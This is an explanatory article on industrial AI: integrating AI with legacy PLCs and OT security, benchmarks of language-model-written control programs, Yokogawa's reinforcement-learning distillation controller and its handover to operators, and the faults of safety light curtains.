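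Companies that sell integration software see connecting AI to old machines as the main obstacle to industrial AI. HiveMQ's *Legacy OT Integration* reports that 48% of respondents to the company's 2026 survey named integration with legacy systems and data silos as a top barrier. HiveMQ uses the survey to promote a product meant to remove that barrier, so the figure is a vendor's claim. Its example is more convincing. Two identical filling machines at different plants have the same sensor, labeled "fill_vol_ml" on one and "FC101_PV" on the other. The second label would usually mean the measured value of flow controller 101, so a model could reasonably take it for a flow rate instead of a volume.

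Programmers who use AI rarely face this problem to the same degree. The source code they give a model defines the system, usually with readable names, and the model can run it to test a guess. The owner of the press has to produce an equivalent description by hand, and most of it won't apply to the next machine.

### Aligning the clocks and checking at the machine

To explain last night's stop, the model needs the events in the right order. Suppose the PLC recorded the stop at 02:14:05 and the gateway recorded a drop in air pressure at 01:14:40. The PLC keeps local time and the gateway keeps universal time, which is an hour behind. After correcting for that hour, the pressure fell 35 seconds after the stop and looks like a consequence of it. But if the PLC's clock loses 1.5 seconds a day and nobody has set it for a month, it is 45 seconds slow. In that case, the press stopped at 02:14:50,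 ten seconds after the pressure fell, and the loss of air may have caused the stop.

The owner can avoid this by having the gateway stamp every value with its own synchronised clock and record the PLC's clock alongside, which shows how far the two have drifted. For older logs, an event recorded in both, such as the first stroke of a shift, gives the difference between the clocks. Data missed through slow sampling can't be recovered afterwards. HiveMQ's example includes a machine that sends data in batches every thirty seconds, and if each batch carries only one time stamp, a ten-second gap between two events in the same batch is lost.

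A technician then has to check the system's readings against the machine. For the air pressure, the technician attaches a calibrated gauge, sets the regulator to 2 bar and then to 6, and notes the system's readings. If they are 1.25 and 3.75, the software is scaled for a 10 bar sensor, but the sensor covers 16. If they are 3 and 7, the sensor measures from vacuum rather than from atmospheric pressure. A comparison at one pressure would reveal an error but not which of the two caused it. The technician has to check the force against the meter's own display during a stroke, because a zero reading on an idle press could be either correct or an error. To identify the on/off signals, the technician operates one switch at a time and watches which bit changes.

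CISA and its partner agencies similarly advise training staff to check AI output after installation against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The work at the machine also leaves the owner with a corrected I/O list, which is useful even if the AI project fails.

### The security cost of a connection

The press was safe from network attacks mainly because it was not connected to a network. Classic Modbus has no passwords or encryption, and the PLC's maker may no longer fix security flaws, so the equipment around the press has to protect it. IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial control system security, has owners divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, the controlled connections between zones. The owner sets each zone a target security level from 1 to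 4, based on how skilled and well-resourced an attacker it should withstand. The press and its gateway could form one zone, with a single conduit through a firewall. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) proposes a related design for insecure old equipment, in which an OPC UA server collects the devices' data and other systems connect to that server.

The AI guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 recommends pushing data out of the OT network rather than giving an AI system standing access to it. Where data has to cross into the business network, the agencies favour one-way transfers and intermediate storage that staff can audit.

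If the MCP server ran on the gateway, every question from the office would require a request into the press's zone. The gateway can instead copy its values to a database outside the zone, where the MCP server reads them. The model then works with data that is a few seconds old, which is fine for explaining why the press stopped last night.

The rebuilt documentation needs protection too. CISA counts network diagrams, logic diagrams and equipment inventories among the data with lasting value to an attacker, and the owner may have uploaded photographs of the control cabinet to a cloud service to recreate such records. CISA advises settling by contract where the data is stored and how the vendor may use it, and asking whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. Individual pressure readings are less sensitive, but a model trained on them may retain information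 about the process for much longer than the plant would.

For a single press, these precautions can cost more than the gateway. An owner who only wants to know the state of the pump may do better with the clamp-on current sensor and a camera on the air gauge, since both can send data over a network not connected to the PLC.

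## Language models that write control programs

Reading data from the press does not change its control program. But suppose the old PLC fails and its maker no longer sells a replacement. The owner still has the corrected I/O list and now needs a new controller and a program that makes the press work as before. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages for writing such programs. Some are graphical, such as ladder diagram, which looks like the relay wiring that PLCs replaced. Structured Text is a textual language that resembles Pascal. Most research on AI-written control code uses Structured Text because it is closest to the code that language models handle well, although Zhang and de Sousa (2024), in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*, point out that the graphical languages still have the most users.

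### From a written requirement to a running press

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that many later systems follow in some form. An engineer writes the requirement in ordinary language, such as "The ram moves down only while the guard is closed and the operator holds both buttons, and it stops at the bottom." A language model turns this into a plan that lists the machine's states and the conditions for moving from one to the next, and then drafts the program. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions the controller can run, checks the draft. If it finds errors, the loop returns only the first error message to the model, because a missing semicolon can cause further errors on the lines below it. The model then repairs the code and submits it again.

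A draft for the press might look like this:

```
FUNCTION_BLOCK PressStroke
VAR_INPUT
    GuardClosed, BothButtons, RamAtBottom : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    DownValve : BOOL;
END_VAR

IF GuardClosed AND BothButtons THEN
    DownValve := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF RamAtBottom THEN
    DownValve := FALSE;
END_IF;
END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
```

This code compiles. It switches the valve on when the guard is closed and the operator presses both buttons, and switches it off when the ram reaches the bottom. The valve stays on in between, because a function block keeps the values of its outputs from one scan to the next.

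| Scan | Guard closed | Both buttons pressed | Ram at bottom | Down valve after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | yes | no | no | on |
| 3 | no | no | no | on |

By the third scan the operator has let go of the buttons and opened the guard, and the program is still signaling the ram to move down. The press's separate safety module would then cut the current to the valve, so this error alone should not crush a hand. But because the program's signal stays on, the ram would start moving again with nobody at the buttons if the module restored the current as soon as the guard closed, without waiting for a reset.

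Formal verification can find this error even if nobody thinks of that sequence. The engineer states a property that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every combination of inputs and stored values that the program can ever get into. The property that exposes the error is:

*At the end of every scan, if DownValve is on, GuardClosed is true.*

A model checker is a program that tests such a property exhaustively. Fakih and colleagues used one named nuXmv. For the press, the checker starts with the valve off and works out the result of one scan for each of the eight combinations of the three inputs. It repeats this from every new state it reaches. The valve's state is the only stored value, so there are only 16 combinations of state and inputs to check. A first scan with the guard closed and both buttons pressed turns the valve on. A second scan with the guard open and the ram above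 the bottom leaves it on, which breaks the property. The checker reports the two scans as a counterexample, and the loop passes them to the language model for another repair.

The model might now change the second condition to "IF RamAtBottom OR NOT GuardClosed". The property then holds in every reachable state, but the program is still wrong, because the ram keeps moving after the operator lets go of the buttons. Nobody stated a property about the buttons, so the checker had no reason to reject the code. A single line would satisfy the whole requirement:

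```
DownValve := GuardClosed AND BothButtons AND NOT RamAtBottom;
```

Larger programs are harder to check because each stored bit can double the number of possible states. A single 16-bit parts counter can multiply that number by 65,536. Checking tools can handle many states at once, but they may still run out of time or memory on a big program.

A proof also doesn't cover the wiring. If the I/O list assigns the guard switch to the wrong terminal, the proven property holds for some other signal. The last step is therefore a test on the machine itself, where a technician might open the guard during a slow stroke with no die fitted and check that the ram stops.

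### What the early success rates counted

The best-known figure from this research is often misreported. Fakih and colleagues raised their success rate from 47% to 72%, and *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes this as success on a manufacturing testbed. In the original paper, the rate is the share of 40 test files for which the generated code compiled. The files came from OSCAT, a public library of PLC functions. The best configuration combined the compiler with an open model that the researchers had trained further on 596 other files from the same library. Zhang and de Sousa worry that the models had already memorised the library, in which case the rate would overstate their skill.

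The team ran a generated program on an automated warehouse, one of four modules in a miniature factory made by Fischertechnik, a construction-kit company. Programming the module by hand took team members 12 hours on average. The pipeline took six minutes, after 32 hours spent preparing the model. The pipeline can therefore produce a program that runs on real hardware, but one program on one module isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

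*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several agents, which retrieved documents, planned, coded, debugged and verified. It tested them on 16 easy and seven medium tasks and reported that the programs for 68% of the easy tasks and 42.3% of the medium ones were verifiable, meaning that the tools could turn them into models for the checker to examine, whether or not they then passed. (Three of seven is 42.9%, so the second figure is probably a slip.) The programs passed the check on 50% of the easy tasks and 28.6% of the medium ones, or ten of the 23 tasks overall. *AutoPLC* (2024) reports a pass rate of 78% on the same 23 tasks.

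Refineries and power stations run on distributed control systems, whose logic engineers often draw as diagrams of connected blocks. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), from ABB, a large maker of control systems, generates these diagrams from control narratives, the prose in which plant designers describe how each section should behave. On 65 test cases from ten narratives, it made 98.6% of the connections correctly, and the researchers estimate that it saves 94 to 96% of the human labour. ABB is building it into its commercial engineering tools.

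Counting connections makes sense if an engineer will correct the diagram, because each wrong connection has to be fixed. The count is a weaker guide to whether a diagram works. If errors fell at random, about half of all diagrams with 50 connections would contain at least one error. The labour saving was found in experiments on written narratives, so it is unlikely to cover commissioning.

### Running the programs instead of compiling them

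Two benchmarks from October 2026 judge programs by what they do. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, give a model a written requirement and compare each output of its program with that of a hidden reference program after every scan. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connect the program to a simulated plant whose sensors respond to its commands, and check whether the plant completes the job. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wrote each program in one attempt, without feedback.

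| What the program had to do | Share that did it |
|---|---|
| Compile (301 short tasks) | 96.7% |
| Match the reference program after every scan (same tasks) | 84.4% |
| Complete a simulated task with one basic function | 84.0% |
| Complete a simulated task in which one job's functions depend on each other | 84.1% |
| Complete a simulated task in which separate jobs share equipment | 24.5% |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the current figures are probably higher.

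Chen and colleagues describe one failure involving a shift register, a row of four bits that a program might use to track which positions on a conveyor hold a part. At each step, the first bit should take a new value and every other bit should take the value of the one before it, so the program has to update the last bit first. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote code that updated the first bit first. The new value overwrote the whole row in one scan, as if every part on the conveyor had vanished at once. Two scans later a reset cleared the row anyway, so the outputs matched the reference again, and a test that checked only the final scan would have passed the program. Such a test would have missed 98 of the 157 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly.

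The tasks in this benchmark are small: the median reference program has 29 lines and the longest has 170. Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, 87% of programs were correct when the reference had at most 20 lines, but only 49% when it had more than 80. The program for a whole production line can run to many thousands of lines of code. Engineers split such programs into blocks, but the blocks still have to work together.

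The failures Kim and colleagues report occur mostly where one device has to wait for another. In one example, a program commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its specified range, the lift rises without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the part. The hard tasks need many more such checks, since two jobs may need the same shuttle at the same time.

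GPT-5.5's programs also broke a stated safety rule, such as a ban on operating without an interlock, in 65% of the hard runs that involved positioning equipment and 32% of those that involved moving workpieces. The reference programs completed all 473 test cases without a violation, so the tasks are feasible. It is less certain how closely the simulated plants resemble real ones, because they leave out contact forces and Kim and colleagues have not compared them with measurements from physical machines.

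A model can also write its own tests, which takes little extra work. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests from the requirement, then write five candidate programs, repair those that didn't compile, and keep the one that did best on the tests. This raised the average share of correct programs across the eight models from 74.6% to 83.3%. In the simulated plants, however, Kim and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they adapted four published systems that combine generation with checking and ran them with GPT-5.5.

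Such checking failed in one of their cases. A program handing a workpiece to a receiver would let go only after the receiver confirmed that it had the part, but the receiver could confirm only after the program had let go, so the machine waited forever. The program had passed formal verification because the system had also generated the properties, and they contained the same misreading of the sensor. Someone who knew the receiver would have written the property to require release before confirmation.

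*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, describes an agent that ties the checks more closely to the code. The agent reviews the program against the requirement, compiles it, and runs it with forced inputs on live controller software. Any later edit cancels all earlier results. On 117 small tasks, an average of 72.6% of programs passed across seven models. But a program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of the stated properties, so the faulty press program could pass with the guard property broken if four others held. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt this system with GPT-4o, its final check accepted 75 programs, six of them wrong, and rejected 42 correct ones.

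Tu and colleagues also adapted 65 larger tasks from ABB's ten narratives and compared each running program's outputs with a reference. Their system averaged 52.2 points out of 100, and the best earlier system averaged 31.4. ABB's 98.6% is higher partly because of the different programming language and models, but also because it is much harder to score well on behaviour than on connections.

### A sorting machine that people had to explain

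The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-INA in Lemgo, Germany, has connected a programming agent to a small real plant. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes the plant, which sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. Magazines supply discs to a conveyor belt, a station can put an insert into a disc, and light sensors tell the colours apart by how much light the discs reflect. A pneumatic cylinder pushes the chrome and red discs off the belt into their boxes, and the black ones fall into a third box.

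The engineer gives the agent four kinds of information about the plant. The I/O list contains each signal's name, address, data type and description. The label table holds the names that the programming software uses, including those of internal variables. The module configuration records which processor and plug-in cards are in the rack. The fourth is the code already on the plant's controller. The agent searches these documents separately from the general manuals, so a question about one of the plant's signals doesn't bring up unrelated handbook passages.

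The agent has four levels of access, and the engineer decides when to move up. At the advisory level, it only answers in text. At the next level, it writes and displays code. At the compile level, the engineer starts the compiler, which returns error messages to the agent. At the deployment level, the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC. In the demonstration, an engineer asked whether blue discs were available, and the agent replied that the plant had only chrome, red and black. The engineer then requested a sequence of five discs, two with inserts, compiled the code and loaded it onto the machine.

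While loading the program, the engineer chose to clear the PLC's latched bits and stored variables. This is harmless on a demonstration machine, but on the press it could erase the record that a part is still in the die, and the next stroke might then hit two sheets at once.

The I/O list and labels did not give the agent enough information to program the machine. The team also had to explain where the magazines are, which sensor value means a magazine is loaded, that the belt carries discs to the right, and the order of the actuators along it. An I/O list gives an actuator's address but not its position along the belt, so a program could use every label correctly and still push the wrong disc off. A capable model might work out some of the layout from photographs or drawings, but somebody would still have to confirm what each sensor means.

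The work covers one demonstration plant with one family of Mitsubishi controllers, and the team has not yet evaluated it quantitatively. They plan to compare programs written with and without the plant's documents. Until then, nobody knows how many errors the documents prevent, or how many more the spoken explanation prevents.

### Copilots, dialects and scarce examples

Several makers of control systems sell programming assistants. Beckhoff introduced a chat assistant for its TwinCAT software in 2023, and B&R offers one for Automation Studio. The Siemens copilot can write, compile and load code within TIA Portal, the company's programming environment. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* reports that these products lack controlled evaluation data, so a buyer has little basis for comparing them. KUKA has put the system of Tu and colleagues into its iiQWorks software, and reports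 that it cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. Although KUKA is describing its own product, the figure comes from real projects, so it is a better guide for the press's owner than a saving measured on test narratives.

Each vendor also has its own dialect. Siemens controllers use a variant of Structured Text, and code for them often fails to compile in CODESYS, an environment that many other controller makers use. *AutoPLC* reports that Claude 3.5, Anthropic's 2024 model, produced code that compiled on 27% of tasks for Siemens and 58% for CODESYS. With vendor examples and documentation and repeated compiler feedback, the rate rose above 90% on both, at an average cost of 13 cents per task. Today's models probably know the dialects better.

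The shortage of examples is harder to fix. Fares (2026) notes in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* that companies can't share their control programs and wiring plans because their customers keep such data private. The data also comes in many formats, and small companies lack the staff to prepare it and the computers to train a model on it. Siemens has these resources, but its assistant is a closed system tied to its own software, and Fares writes that even Siemens struggles to get data from other companies.

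The benchmarks reflect the same shortage. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub widely for Structured Text, but more than half of their tasks came from three repositories. Kim and colleagues drew on 2,201 industrial project files and documents but had to invent new tasks because the originals are confidential.

A small company may not need its own model for simple program changes. Fares reports tests of a general open model from 2024 on RAPID, ABB's language for programming robots. The model received only instructions and a few examples. It changed the arguments of movement commands correctly in more than 99% of cases. It reversed a whole movement routine correctly in 77% of cases with German prompts and 84% with English ones.

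### Why the tests cost more

When a model writes ordinary software, it can often run the project's tests within minutes on a copy of the code, read the failures and try again many times. A failed attempt uses a little computing time. AI developers also train models by rewarding them for code that passes such tests.

A thousand ten-second test strokes on the press would take nearly three hours of production time, and a bad program could crack the die on the first one. A technician has to deliberately create the situations that matter most, such as a broken wire, a sticking valve or a guard that opens in mid-stroke. A simulated press would be faster and safer, but somebody has to build it and check it against the real one.

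Writing down the right answers is difficult even when no machine is involved. Engineers reviewed the 117 small tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found defects, including wrong constants and contradictions, in the expected answers for 43 of them. Those were short, published exercises, whereas there may be no one who remembers whether the press's ram is supposed to pause before it rises.

If the owner had recorded the old PLC's inputs and outputs while it still worked, they could test the new program against the recording, much as Chen and colleagues compare a program with its reference. The gateway from the data project is poorly suited to making this recording, because it requests values far less often than the PLC scans. In Chen and colleagues' tests, checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of the 157 faulty programs. A recording also includes any mistakes the old program made during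 that time and leaves out situations that didn't occur.

Unlike most office software, PLC programs use a fixed amount of memory and start again with every scan, so a model checker can often examine a single block completely. Some properties also apply to more than one machine. An engineer can write one rule that the ram must never move down while the guard is open and use it for every press in the plant, but still has to find out which terminal carries the guard signal on each press.

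## A learning controller in a chemical plant, and the cost of slow trials

A thousand test strokes on the hydraulic press take about three hours, but a thousand trials on a chemical process can take half a year, because each change needs hours to show its full effect. That is a problem for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, nevertheless installed a reinforcement-learning controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where it operates two valves on a distillation column. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began and has belonged to ENEOS Materials since April 2022.

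### Two valves that operators set by hand

The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat vaporises part of the mixture, the substance that boils more easily rises, and the rest runs back down. Butadiene is hard to separate because the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant heats the column with cheap waste heat and expensive steam. The liquid level in the column has to stay close to a target or product quality falls, and sudden rain can cool the equipment enough to disturb the level.

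Most process plants use PID controllers for such jobs. A PID controller sets a valve based on the present gap between measurement and target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, a product page, PID control becomes difficult with large disturbances or a long dead time, the delay before a valve movement has any effect. If the dead time is twenty minutes, the first correction doesn't affect the gap for twenty minutes, so the controller keeps correcting and overshoots.

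A more elaborate method, advanced process control, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and gives the PID controllers their targets. Yokogawa (2022), announcing its trial with JSR, says this method works poorly with rapid vaporisation, major changes in raw materials and changes to the machinery. Yokogawa sells the alternative, so it has a reason to stress these limits. But the plant's own staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with both their control system and advanced process control, so operators set the valves by hand, day and night.

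### How the controller learns

A reinforcement-learning program takes an action, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state of the plant. For the column, the state consists of measurements such as the liquid level, and the actions are valve settings.

The reward has to combine conflicting goals. Suppose an engineer deducts one point for each percentage point by which the level misses its target and half a point for each tonne of steam. A setting that leaves the level 2 points off and uses 3 tonnes scores −3.5, while one that leaves it 1 point off and uses 6 tonnes scores −4, so the program learns to choose the first. If the engineer doubles the penalty for the level, the scores become −5.5 and −5, and the program learns to choose the second. These numbers are invented, but the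 real design is just as sensitive to the size of the penalties. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa in 2018, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning.

The algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), and each part of the name describes a way of learning from fewer trials. Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can move in one round of learning. In each round, the program looks for the policy that maximises

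expected total reward − (1/η) × (distance between the new policy and the old one).

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and η sets how fast the policy may change. A bad valve setting may look good by luck after only a few trials, and the second term keeps one lucky result from overturning the policy. The kernel part estimates the value of an unvisited state from similar states the program has visited.

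The factorial part of FKDPP deals with the growth in combinations as valves are added. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have nearly ten million. Learning five values for each valve separately means learning only 50 for all ten. Yokogawa states on its product page that FKDPP needs fewer trials than general reinforcement learning, but gives no number.

### A thousand trials on a real column

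If the column takes four hours to settle after a change, six trials fit into a day, and 1,000 trials take about 167 days. In the same period, a software test suite that takes ten minutes could run 24,000 times on one computer. A software company could also rent a hundred computers to run more tests at once, but the chemical company can't rent more columns.

Small improvements take many trials to detect because the process also varies by itself. If steam use differs by 10% from one run to the next for no known reason, an engineer needs about 390 runs with the old setting and 390 with the new one to detect a 2% saving, under the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. At six runs a day, that takes 131 days. A 40% saving would show up within a few runs.

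The column also has to keep producing during the trials. A poor setting can make butadiene that fails the specification, which the plant has to reprocess or discard. Frequent movements wear out the valves, and a bad setting can trip a safety system and stop the unit. The cost of an hour of downtime depends on the profit per tonne, the restart time, and how much stock the next unit has in its tanks. Suppose a stopped column loses $10,000 an hour and needs twelve hours to get back to making good product. If one trial in 200 stops it, 1,000 trials cause five stops and cost $600,000. If the better policy saves two tonnes of steam an hour at $30 a tonne, it saves about $526,000 a year, so learning on the real column would cost more than the first year's savings.

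A programmer can also start every test from the same saved state, but a column changes between trials. By the five-hundredth, its heat exchangers are dirtier, the weather is different and the raw material may be too, and any of these could explain a change in steam use. Some conditions come only once a year. The first long run at Yokkaichi took place entirely in January and February, and the companies needed most of another year to see how the controller handled summer.

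### Learning on a simulator

Yokogawa avoided most of these trials by training the controller on a simulated plant. Its engineers built the model from the plant's design information, using OmegaLand, simulation software from a Yokogawa subsidiary. If a simulator runs 100 times faster than the plant, a four-hour trial takes 2.4 minutes and 1,000 trials take 40 hours, or four hours with ten copies running at once. The engineers can start every trial from the same state, simulate a rainstorm whenever they need one, and let the program make mistakes that would ruin real product.

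A simulator built from design information describes the plant as its designers intended it, and a working plant departs from that in several ways.

- **Friction.** A worn valve may stay where it is when the controller asks for 41% and then 42%, and jump when it asks for 43%. A program trained on a perfect valve learns small, precise movements that the real valve ignores and then carries out all at once.
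- **Fouling.** The heat that passes through a heat exchanger is proportional to its heat-transfer coefficient, which falls as deposits build up. If it falls by 20%, the exchanger delivers 20% less waste heat at the same temperatures, and a policy that counts on the missing heat leaves the column too cold.
- **Sensor drift.** If the level sensor reads three points too high, the controller holds the display at its target while the true level sits three points below it.
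- **Rare faults.** A simulator can include a broken pump or a blocked pipe, but only if somebody thinks of it and knows roughly how the plant would behave.

Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse because it searches for whatever earns the most reward, including the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overstates the available waste heat on cold days, the program learns to close the steam valve then. One remedy is to train on many versions of the simulator, for example with clean, dirty and very dirty exchangers. The policy is then more robust but usually also more cautious, so it saves less.

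Another remedy is a digital twin, a computer model that engineers update with measurements from the real plant. If the temperatures imply that a heat exchanger passes less heat than before, the twin can lower the exchanger's heat-transfer coefficient. That adjustment may be wrong, because a drifting temperature sensor can produce the same readings as a layer of dirt. As with the press's air gauge, someone needs a second instrument to tell them apart.

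### From the simulator to the valves

Before letting the controller operate the column, Yokogawa and JSR checked it against the plant's past operating data. They looked at whether its choices were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. The data only show how the column responded to the operators' settings, so this check couldn't establish what would have happened when the AI's choices differed from theirs.

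The companies then fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews at the plant, adds that operators at this stage typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves, so a person saw every change before it took effect.

Finally, the engineers connected the AI to CENTUM VP, the plant's existing control system. They kept the interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and agreed how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. On 17 January 2022 the AI began setting the two valves directly, and it did so for 35 days. Some operators were nervous, and a member of the production team recalls them phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

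If the column took four hours to settle, the 35-day run had time for only 210 settling periods. The run took up about 6% of a project that began in August 2020, so the simulator had moved most of the work off the column and into modelling, checking and engineering. The companies do not say how long each of these took. Later projects should be quicker, because this was Yokogawa's first of the kind and pandemic restrictions kept the two teams from meeting in person until the end. Japan's economy ministry also subsidised the project, which makes it a poor guide to what a company would spend without a subsidy.

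The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and on 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. Automating the two valves had taken 31 months from the start of the project to adoption.

### What the 40% refers to

Yokogawa (2023), the joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, reports that the AI cut steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column also uses steam for other purposes, the percentage saving for the whole column would be smaller. For example, if 4 of every 10 tonnes of steam held the level, cutting those 4 tonnes by 40% would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total. The later case study reports a 40% reduction in steam usage without the footnote.

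The emissions figure is the carbon dioxide that corresponds to the saved steam, so it isn't a separate result. The comparison is between two periods rather than two columns running side by side, so differences in weather, raw material or production rate may explain part of the saving. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because the AI ran for nearly a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C.

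The companies report that the AI made only product fit for shipment, which eliminated losses from off-specification batches. They do not say how many such batches the operators used to produce, so outsiders cannot tell how much quality improved. Staff say the AI keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and they want to reach 2%.

Yokogawa's two accounts differ on how well the trained model carried over. The 2023 announcement describes the model as robust because the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The case study reports that a new version with higher stability began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown, and that Yokogawa built it using data on how the AI had behaved. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the new one worked better. Either way, the engineers kept improving the model after simulator training,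 using what they had learned on the real column. The companies' written accounts don't include how far the simulator's predictions missed the plant's measurements, which would be the most useful number for the next buyer.

### Handing the valves back

The staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. The plant's safety instrumentation works independently of the AI, so they would do this to keep production steady rather than to prevent an accident. The accounts describe people making the switch and don't mention an automatic one.

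A control engineer could automate the handover from the AI to the operator by defining the range of conditions in which the team has tested the AI, such as feed rates between 80% and 110% of normal. If a measurement leaves that range, or a sensor reading stops changing in a way that suggests a fault, the control system switches the valves to manual control and alerts the operator. If the AI has the steam valve at 38% and the operator's last manual setting was 52%, restoring the old setting would send a surge of heat into the column. The control system therefore copies the current 38% into the manual setting, and the operator adjusts from there. It should also wait until conditions have been back in range for a while before it returns control to the AI, or control may switch back and forth every few minutes.

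Choosing the range of conditions in which the AI controls the column is harder than programming the switch. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", without specifying the limit. With a narrow range, the AI must often hand back control, perhaps in the bad weather for which the plant wanted it, while a wide range relies on behaviour that nobody has observed.

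Before the AI, an experienced operator normally controlled these two valves by hand, because no conventional controller could. ENEOS Materials says it adopted the AI partly because such operators are retiring. The plant may therefore need to schedule manual shifts or train staff on the simulator so that its remaining operators can still take over.

### From one column to a standard product

The largest later deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* (2025) describes several coordinated FKDPP agents that control the unit removing acid gases from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive the gases out so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, and introduced them in three phases until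 they controlled the unit's core process.

In the initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures, and they did not state the baseline. The savings in amine and steam are probably linked, because a plant that circulates less liquid has less to heat. These savings are much smaller than the 40% at Yokkaichi, though the figures measure different things.

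Yokogawa (2026) announced on 17 November that the next version of its control system, CENTUM R7.02, would include AI control. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, reports that the function now comes as standard. The AI function runs inside the controller that handles the plant's ordinary control loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens, much as they follow a PID loop. The new version also includes a software sensor, which estimates quantities such as product concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

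This removes much of the integration work that JSR's engineers had to do. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could in principle add the function without a separate integration project. But each plant still needs a simulator of its own process to train the AI, and its staff must still evaluate the trained AI before using it.

### Language-model agents with a digital twin

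A language model can also use a digital twin, and it doesn't need to learn each plant by trial and error. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, proposes a design with three layers. The digital twin sits between the physical equipment at the bottom and the language model at the top, and gives the model a description of the plant's current state and a set of functions it can call.

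The design breaks a requested task into a process, matches each step to a service, and assigns the service to a resource that can perform it. If a user asks a modular production line for a drilled and painted part, the model plans the order of drilling and painting and finds a service for each, and the twin passes the commands to the right machines. In one of Xia's demonstrations, the agent picks settings by trying them in a simulation. On the column, such an agent might try three steam settings on the twin overnight and recommend one to the operator in the morning.

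FKDPP learns beforehand and then applies a finished policy, whereas the language model generates a plan when a request arrives. The language model is therefore more flexible with unusual requests, but slower and harder to check in advance. Xia's prototypes carried out most tasks correctly. The stated limits are the computing power that language models require, the need for people to step in when safety is at stake, and the dependence on precise digital representations of the plant.

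In *Before The Robot Arrives*, Saifoulline (2026) sees a similar role for agents, which help engineers find what could go wrong before a machine is installed and leave the approval to people. A refinery may already have a suitable simulator for training its operators, but building one for a single old press could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

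## Certifying an AI camera that stops a machine

The AI at Yokkaichi can misjudge a valve without endangering anyone because the plant's safety instruments work independently of it. An AI that has to protect people itself has no such backup. Suppose the owner of the hydraulic press wants to replace the guard door, which the operator opens and closes on every stroke, with a camera above the die. A neural network checks each image for any part of a person in the danger zone and stops the ram if it finds one. The camera then takes over the safety function of the door switches, which needs PL e on a fast press loaded by hand. An assessor will compare the proposal with the light curtain, which many presses already use for this purpose.

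### The faults of a light curtain

A light curtain consists of two bars, one on each side of the opening, with a row of infrared beams between them. When a hand interrupts a beam, the receiving bar switches off its outputs and the ram stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives light curtains as an example of Type 4 protective equipment, the highest grade under the standard IEC 61496. A beam either arrives or doesn't, so an engineer can go through the faults one at a time.

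| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A light source burns out | The beam looks interrupted and the press stops | None needed |
| A receiver sticks at "light" | The curtain misses a hand | The curtain switches each beam off in turn and checks that the receiver sees dark |
| A shiny surface reflects light around the hand | The curtain misses a hand | Narrow beams, and a minimum distance from reflective surfaces |
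| An output welds shut | The stop signal doesn't get through | Two outputs that the curtain tests regularly |
| Someone reaches over the top | No beam is interrupted | A taller curtain or fixed fencing |

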